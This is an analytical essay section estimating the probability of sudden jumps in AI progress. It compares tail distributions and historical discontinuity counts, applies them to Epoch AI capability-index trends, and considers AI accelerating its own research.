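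## What each distribution implies for the chance of a sudden AI jump

The AI record is too short to show how often rare jumps occur, so any estimate of their probability depends heavily on the distribution the forecaster assumes. To show how much, the calculations below estimate the chance, in any given year, of a ten-year jump for a technology whose log cost falls by an average of 0.10 a year. They are an original illustration, not a published forecast.

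### A ten-year jump under three distributions

The straight line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to 53 technologies gives this one a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.10 = 0.096. In a ten-year jump, its cost would fall by 63% in a year instead of the usual 10%. Nine of those ten years of progress are a surprise, so

z = 9 × 0.10/0.096 = 9.375 standard deviations.

If shocks are normal, the chance of exceeding a large z is approximately

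e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

This fraction is 8.2 × 10⁻²⁰ divided by 23.5, which is about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, or 1 in 290 billion billion.

A Student t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom has a variance of 7/5, so it has to be rescaled to the same volatility. With a = arctan(z/√5) = 1.337, the chance of a larger surprise is

½ − (1/π)·[a + sin a·(cos a + (2/3)cos³a + (8/15)cos⁵a)],

which comes to 5.4 in a million, or 1 in 190,000.

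For 3 degrees of freedom, the formula is the one used earlier to compare normal and heavy tails:

(1/π)·[arctan(1/z) − z/(1+z²)] = (0.10626 − 0.10547)/π = 0.00025,

or 1 in 3,900.

All three distributions have the same average and volatility, and twenty years of data from one technology would rarely be enough to tell them apart. Yet a ten-year jump is about 70 million billion times as likely under the last as under the first. The normal model's figure of 1 in 290 billion billion can't be taken literally, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than that.

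### When the volatility is only an estimate

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the true drift and volatility. Someone with only five past changes has to allow for the possibility that those years were unusually calm. Farmer and Lafond's error formula does this, with a one-year variance of 1.2K² and a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom. If the estimated volatility equals the estimated drift, a ten-year jump measures

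x = 9/√1.2 = 8.2

units. The chance of exceeding x is

½ − ½·[x/√(4+x²)]·[1 + 2/(4+x²)],

which is 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700. With an estimated volatility of 0.096 instead of 0.10, it is 1 in 1,950. Normal shocks of uncertain size therefore make a ten-year jump about twice as likely as Student t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom and a known volatility.

The tail is heavy here because the forecaster doesn't know the true volatility. If it is three times the estimate, a ten-year jump is only about three standard deviations. The tail thins quickly with more data. With 33 past changes, as for solar modules, the chance of such a jump drops to 1 in 13 billion.

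Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that a typical technology's volatility differs from the fitted value by a factor of about 1.5. Suppose a forecaster knows the drift but has no record of the yearly changes, and treats the logarithm of the volatility as normally distributed around the fitted value with that spread. Normal shocks then produce a ten-year jump with a probability of about 1 in 110,000 a year. This is probably too high, since part of the spread is estimation error in short records. Even so, a forecaster who assumes normal noise must accept an astronomically small probability only if the volatility is known very precisely.

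### Adding separate jumps or changes of drift

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of a jump by counting past jumps instead of extrapolating from ordinary years. The model for this combines normally distributed noise in most years with a separate yearly chance of a jump from another cause, such as a new method.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities worth more than ten years of progress in 38 trends. It judged 20 of these to be robust, meaning that the new figure clearly departed from a well-established trend, and 14 of the 20 were worth at least a century of progress. The average trend had 0.001 of these large, robust discontinuities a year. If the smaller robust ones were spread over time in the same way, the rate for all robust discontinuities is 0.001 × 20/14 = 0.0014 a year, or 1 in 700. Including the doubtful cases raises it to about 1 in 160.

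The lower rate is compatible with the cost data, which could at best rule out rates above about 0.3% a year. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and describes its results as a loose upper bound. But some of its trends go back thousands of years, and long early periods with few recorded advances may make the yearly average lower than the modern rate.

A faster drift mostly shows up as a run of good years rather than a sudden jump. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the drift permanently goes from −0.10 to −0.25. The 1% is an assumption, but the speedup is similar to the one Epoch AI found for reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as earlier models. After the change, ten years of progress at the old rate would take four. A ten-year jump in the year of the change would still require a surprise of 0.75, or 7.8 standard deviations.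 The chance of both the change and such a surprise in any given year is 1 in 36 million billion, or 1 in 560,000 if volatility also rose to 0.21, as the fitted line implies.

Real events can combine a jump with a change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new material in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The jump from the material equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Airspeed records rose by 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956 and by 129 mph a year afterwards. The jump from the aircraft equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate.

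### Smaller jumps and longer periods

The next table repeats the calculation for jumps of two, three and five years, which require surprises of 1.0, 2.1 and 4.2 standard deviations.

| Model | 2-year jump | 3-year jump | 5-year jump | 10-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 1 in 7 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 290 billion billion |
| Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | 1 in 8 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 190,000 |
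| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 12 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 365 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Normal shocks, only five past changes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 1,950 |
| Normal shocks plus separate jumps | 1 in 7 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 700 |
| Normal shocks, 1% chance of faster drift | 1 in 6 | 1 in 47 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 billion billion to 1 in 36 million billion |

In the last cell, the smaller chance applies if the drift stays the same, and the larger one includes the possibility of a change.

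The chance of a three-year jump hardly depends on the shape of the tail. If the volatility is known, every model gives a chance between 1 in 46 and 1 in 55. Two-year jumps are also common under all of them. The models' estimates start to differ noticeably at about five years, and at ten years they depend almost entirely on the assumed tail or the count of past jumps. The separate-jump model gives nearly the same chance for five and ten years only because AI Impacts did not record jumps of less than ten years, so the model's five-year figure is probably too low.

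The ranking changes over longer periods, for example when the question is whether the same technology will make twenty years of progress in the next ten.

| Model | Chance of twenty years' progress in ten |
|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 1 in 2,000 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 320 |
| Normal shocks, carry-over of 0.63 | 1 in 140 |
| Normal shocks plus separate jumps | 1 in 70 |
| Normal shocks, 1% chance of faster drift | 1 in 26 |
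| Normal shocks, only five past changes | 1 in 15 |

A possible change in drift adds almost nothing to the chance of ten years' progress in a single year, but it makes a doubled pace over a decade about 80 times as likely. For the forecaster with five past changes, the main risk is a wrong estimate of the drift. Heavy tails matter much less over a decade because the shocks partly average out.

### The same calculation for AI

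AI now improves more in a year than it did before reasoning models. Epoch AI's ECI trend was 6 points a year then and is 14 now, so two years of progress at the old rate, or 12 points, takes about ten months at the current rate. Three years of progress at the old rate now takes about 15 months, five years takes about 26 months, and ten years takes about 51 months.

The 12 steps between record reasoning models average 2.15 points, with a standard deviation of 1.54, and new records arrived at a rate of 6.9 a year. If step sizes follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a step exceeds x points is

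e^(−x/2.15).

This treats the average step as known. Allowing for the fact that it comes from only 12 steps, which add up to 25.8 points, changes the chance to

(1 + x/25.8)^(−12).

Uncertainty about the average step size turns a thin exponential tail into a power-law tail. The chance of a 12-point step rises from 0.4% to 1.0% per record, and from about 2.6% to 6.9% over a year.

The table gives the approximate chance that at least one new record in a year will be a step of a given size. The normal column allows for uncertainty about the average and standard deviation, while the Student t column treats them as known.

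| Step, in years at the old rate | Months at the current rate | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Exponential | Exponential, average uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (12 points) | 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 185 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 15 |
| 3 years (18 points) | 15 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 83 |
| 5 years (30 points) | 26 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

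The smallest of these steps would be twice the largest of the 12 on record, so every figure in the table is an extrapolation. The exponential columns are probably too high for the 12-point step, because the recorded steps vary less than exponentially distributed steps would. The normal column is probably too low, because steps between records are always positive and tend to be skewed. A forecaster could reasonably put the yearly chance of a ten-month leap in one release between well under 1% and several per cent.

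Epoch AI's researchers allow for uncertainty in a similar way in their forecast range, by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding Student t scatter around each line. For 1 January 2027, the trend is 170 and the 90% range for a new record is 166.2 to 176.4. The method therefore gives a 5% chance that a record set on that date would be more than 6.4 points above the trend, which is between five and six months ahead of it. Past records scattered around the trend by only 1.2 points, so much of the range reflects uncertainty about the scores and the trend.

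Another change of drift seems much more likely than a leap of several years in one release. The ECI records used for the two trends cover a little over three years and include one clear change of rate. One change in that time is compatible with both a yearly chance of about 1% and roughly one change every year. The size of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change in the ECI to April 2024 and estimated that progress became 90% faster, but the trends of 6 and 14 points imply an increase of about 130%. The same article found a 40% increase for METR's time horizon in October 2024. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take 63 months after a 90% increase and 86 months after a 40% increase.

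### Whether past technologies are a guide to AI

Data on beer, aluminium and industrial chemicals may be a poor guide to AI, but AI Impacts also examined two AI records, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' review of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), puts the largest jump in that record, in 2007, at a little over five years. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which fell sharply in 2012 when a neural network called AlexNet won. AI Impacts had only two earlier years to compare that drop with, so the lack of a large discontinuity in this record is weak evidence.

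Large discontinuities have been rare, even though people have discovered many simple and valuable things. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to people who expect AI to be different because intelligence may depend on a single simple idea that would bring a large gain at once to whoever found it. The historical record is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show whether intelligence is simpler than other inventions. Even if it is, the gains could come gradually, as they did with the Transformer.

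A sudden increase in spending could also cause a leap. A comment on the essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* considered a secret government project that spent about a trillion dollars when leading AI projects cost about $100 million. Training computation was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold difference equalled slightly less than four years of growth. Such fast growth makes it hard to get ten years ahead by spending more, but it also means that a lead of a few years would be enormous in practice, even though it would hardly count in AI Impacts' data.

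### Whether the choice of measure decides the answer

The choice of measure changes these probabilities at least as much as the choice of distribution. AI Impacts sorted its trends by the quantity measured.

| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities of over 10 years | Of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
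| Approximate performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Measures of a single product feature averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for measures closer to what the product is for. The ECI is closer to the second kind, which suggests a lower chance of a jump than the overall count does. But that group has only six trends, so the difference is far from certain.

AI Impacts also gives a theoretical reason why jumps should be smaller in measures of value. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed a certain speed, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this argument. They were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness.

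The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern was a discontinuity of about 400 years in ship size if the earlier trend was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years if growth was already accelerating along a hyperbola. For AI, the size of a jump can also depend on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, compared with an expected factor of about 4. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, so switching from METR's tasks to the easy-to-check ones would produce a 17-month jump without any change in the models.

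A general index can also miss a jump in a single important skill. Another commenter on the essay argued that a leap in any strategically important skill would count, even if overall capability did not leap. If thirty independent skills each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a jump each year, the chance of at least one jump in a given year would be about 3%. Skills tend to improve together, which lowers that figure, but it will still be higher than the chance for any one skill chosen in advance. The fitted distributions are most useful when the forecaster names the measure beforehand.

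### AI that speeds up AI research

The most serious objection is that AI may change the process that produced the data. All the historical records come from research done by people. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the drift may rise with capability, and a distribution that described earlier years perfectly would then be wrong for later ones.

AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate. It also notes that a loop would not strictly produce a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last. But a fast loop could still produce many years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose the rate of progress on the ECI started at 14 points a year and doubled smoothly every year. The first year would bring 1.4 years of progress at the starting rate, the second 2.9, the third 5.8 and the fourth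 11.5, so the fourth year would be a ten-year jump even with no unusual shock.

There is already some evidence of feedback, although its strength is uncertain. A Redwood Research author expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research, and METR later attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to that cause. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten highly accurate general forecasters about a scenario with stronger feedback, in which AI matches the best human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027 and progress then becomes more than three times as fast.

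The possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement hardly affects the calculated chance of a jump in the next release, since a few months of faster research can add only a limited amount. Over several years, that possibility makes models with constant drift unreliable. The drift-change model is then the most relevant, but its key input, the yearly chance of a change in drift, can't be estimated from old technologies that did not help to improve themselves.

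### Published estimates

AI Impacts calls the base rate of large discontinuities, meaning at least a century of progress at once, "extremely low". It finds no argument convincing enough to expect a higher rate for AI, though it considers the question open. *A prior for technological discontinuities* judges that 12 of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list had a big discontinuity, and assumes that a third of these would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. It estimates that about 10% of technologies have such a discontinuity, with a chance of about 1% a year for those that do, or 0.1% a year overall. For AI, it raises the two figures to 30% and 2%, or 0.6% a year overall, but acknowledges that this adjustment is not principled and might apply only while humans do the research. For the example technology, even the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom gives a hundred-year jump a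 chance of only about 1 in 5 million a year. None of the fitted distributions could therefore have produced the essay's estimates, which rest on its author's reading of history.
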